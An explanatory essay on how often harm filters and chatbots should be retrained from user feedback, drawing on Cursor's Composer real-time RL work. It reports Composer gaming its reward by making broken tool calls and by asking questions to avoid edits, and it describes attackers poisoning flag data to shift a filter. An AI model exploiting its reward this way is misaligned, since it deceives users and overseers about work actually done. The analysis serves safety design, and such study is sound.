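Slow retraining lets new harms continue for longer. Suppose users discover a wording that makes the chatbot give dangerous dieting advice, and it does so 50 times a day. A provider that retrains monthly and holds flags for a month before using them could take two months to respond. By then, the chatbot would have given the advice about 3,000 times.

Fast retraining creates the opposite risk, that bad labels will affect many versions before anyone notices them. If investigators need 20 days to expose a campaign, monthly retraining lets its flags into one version at most, while daily retraining lets them into about 20. The number of versions matters because feedback increases the error with each round. If attackers add five percentage points to a topic's flag rate and the feedback coefficient is 0.9, the filter's score for the topic rises by five points after one round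 and by about 44 after 20. Users might not react fully within a day, which would make the increase smaller.

Composer, the Cursor coding model that learned to make broken tool calls, is the best public example of very fast retraining. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. The system collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from interactions with the current model, converts users' reactions into rewards and uses these to adjust the model's weights. Engineers then run automated tests and release the new version if it shows no significant regression.

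One technical advantage of retraining quickly is that the rewards reflect the model's current behaviour, because the model being trained is almost the same as the one users were reacting to. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test, the approach increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These gains are encouraging, but both measures rely on users' reactions, the same kind of signal used to train the model. Such measures are more convincing for code than they would be for safety, because a programmer usually finds out whether an edit works.

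The automated tests did not prevent every problem. When Composer learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits, it began editing less often. Engineers noticed because they were tracking what the model did as well as how users rated it, and they changed the reward. Without that change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. A chatbot provider could similarly track refusals, clarifying questions and the length of responses.

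Jackson and colleagues argue that a model finds it harder to get away with cheating on real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to finish a task will object when it fails them, and their complaints reveal its attempts to exploit the reward. That argument depends on users noticing the failure and minding it. Composer's users typically react within an hour, but someone who follows dangerous dieting advice may not feel ill for days, and the simulated users who liked harmful encouragement in Williams and colleagues' experiment had nothing to complain about. Composer's record is therefore only indirect evidence about harm filters, and it probably makes fast retraining of those filters look safer than it would be.

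Human review is also difficult at that pace. If reviewers spent three minutes on each of 300 responses, every version would need 15 hours of review. A new version every five hours would require 72 hours of review a day. The limits on change per round would also offer little protection. The block rate that rose from 0.1% to almost 6% in ten rounds would take ten months to do so with monthly retraining, but about two days on Composer's schedule. A provider that retrains this often should instead limit the total change per week or month.

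Providers can avoid some of this conflict by applying some remedies faster than others. Temporary blocks can deal with urgent, confirmed harms the same day, provided each block has an expiry date. Retraining can then wait until investigators have checked the flags and reviewers have judged enough changed decisions.

Monthly retraining is a sensible starting point for a filter that learns from harm reports. A provider could move to weekly releases once it can audit each version before replacing it and, according to its own records, usually discovers bad batches of flags within a week. If investigators keep finding flagging campaigns only after two or three versions have been trained on them, the provider is retraining too often.
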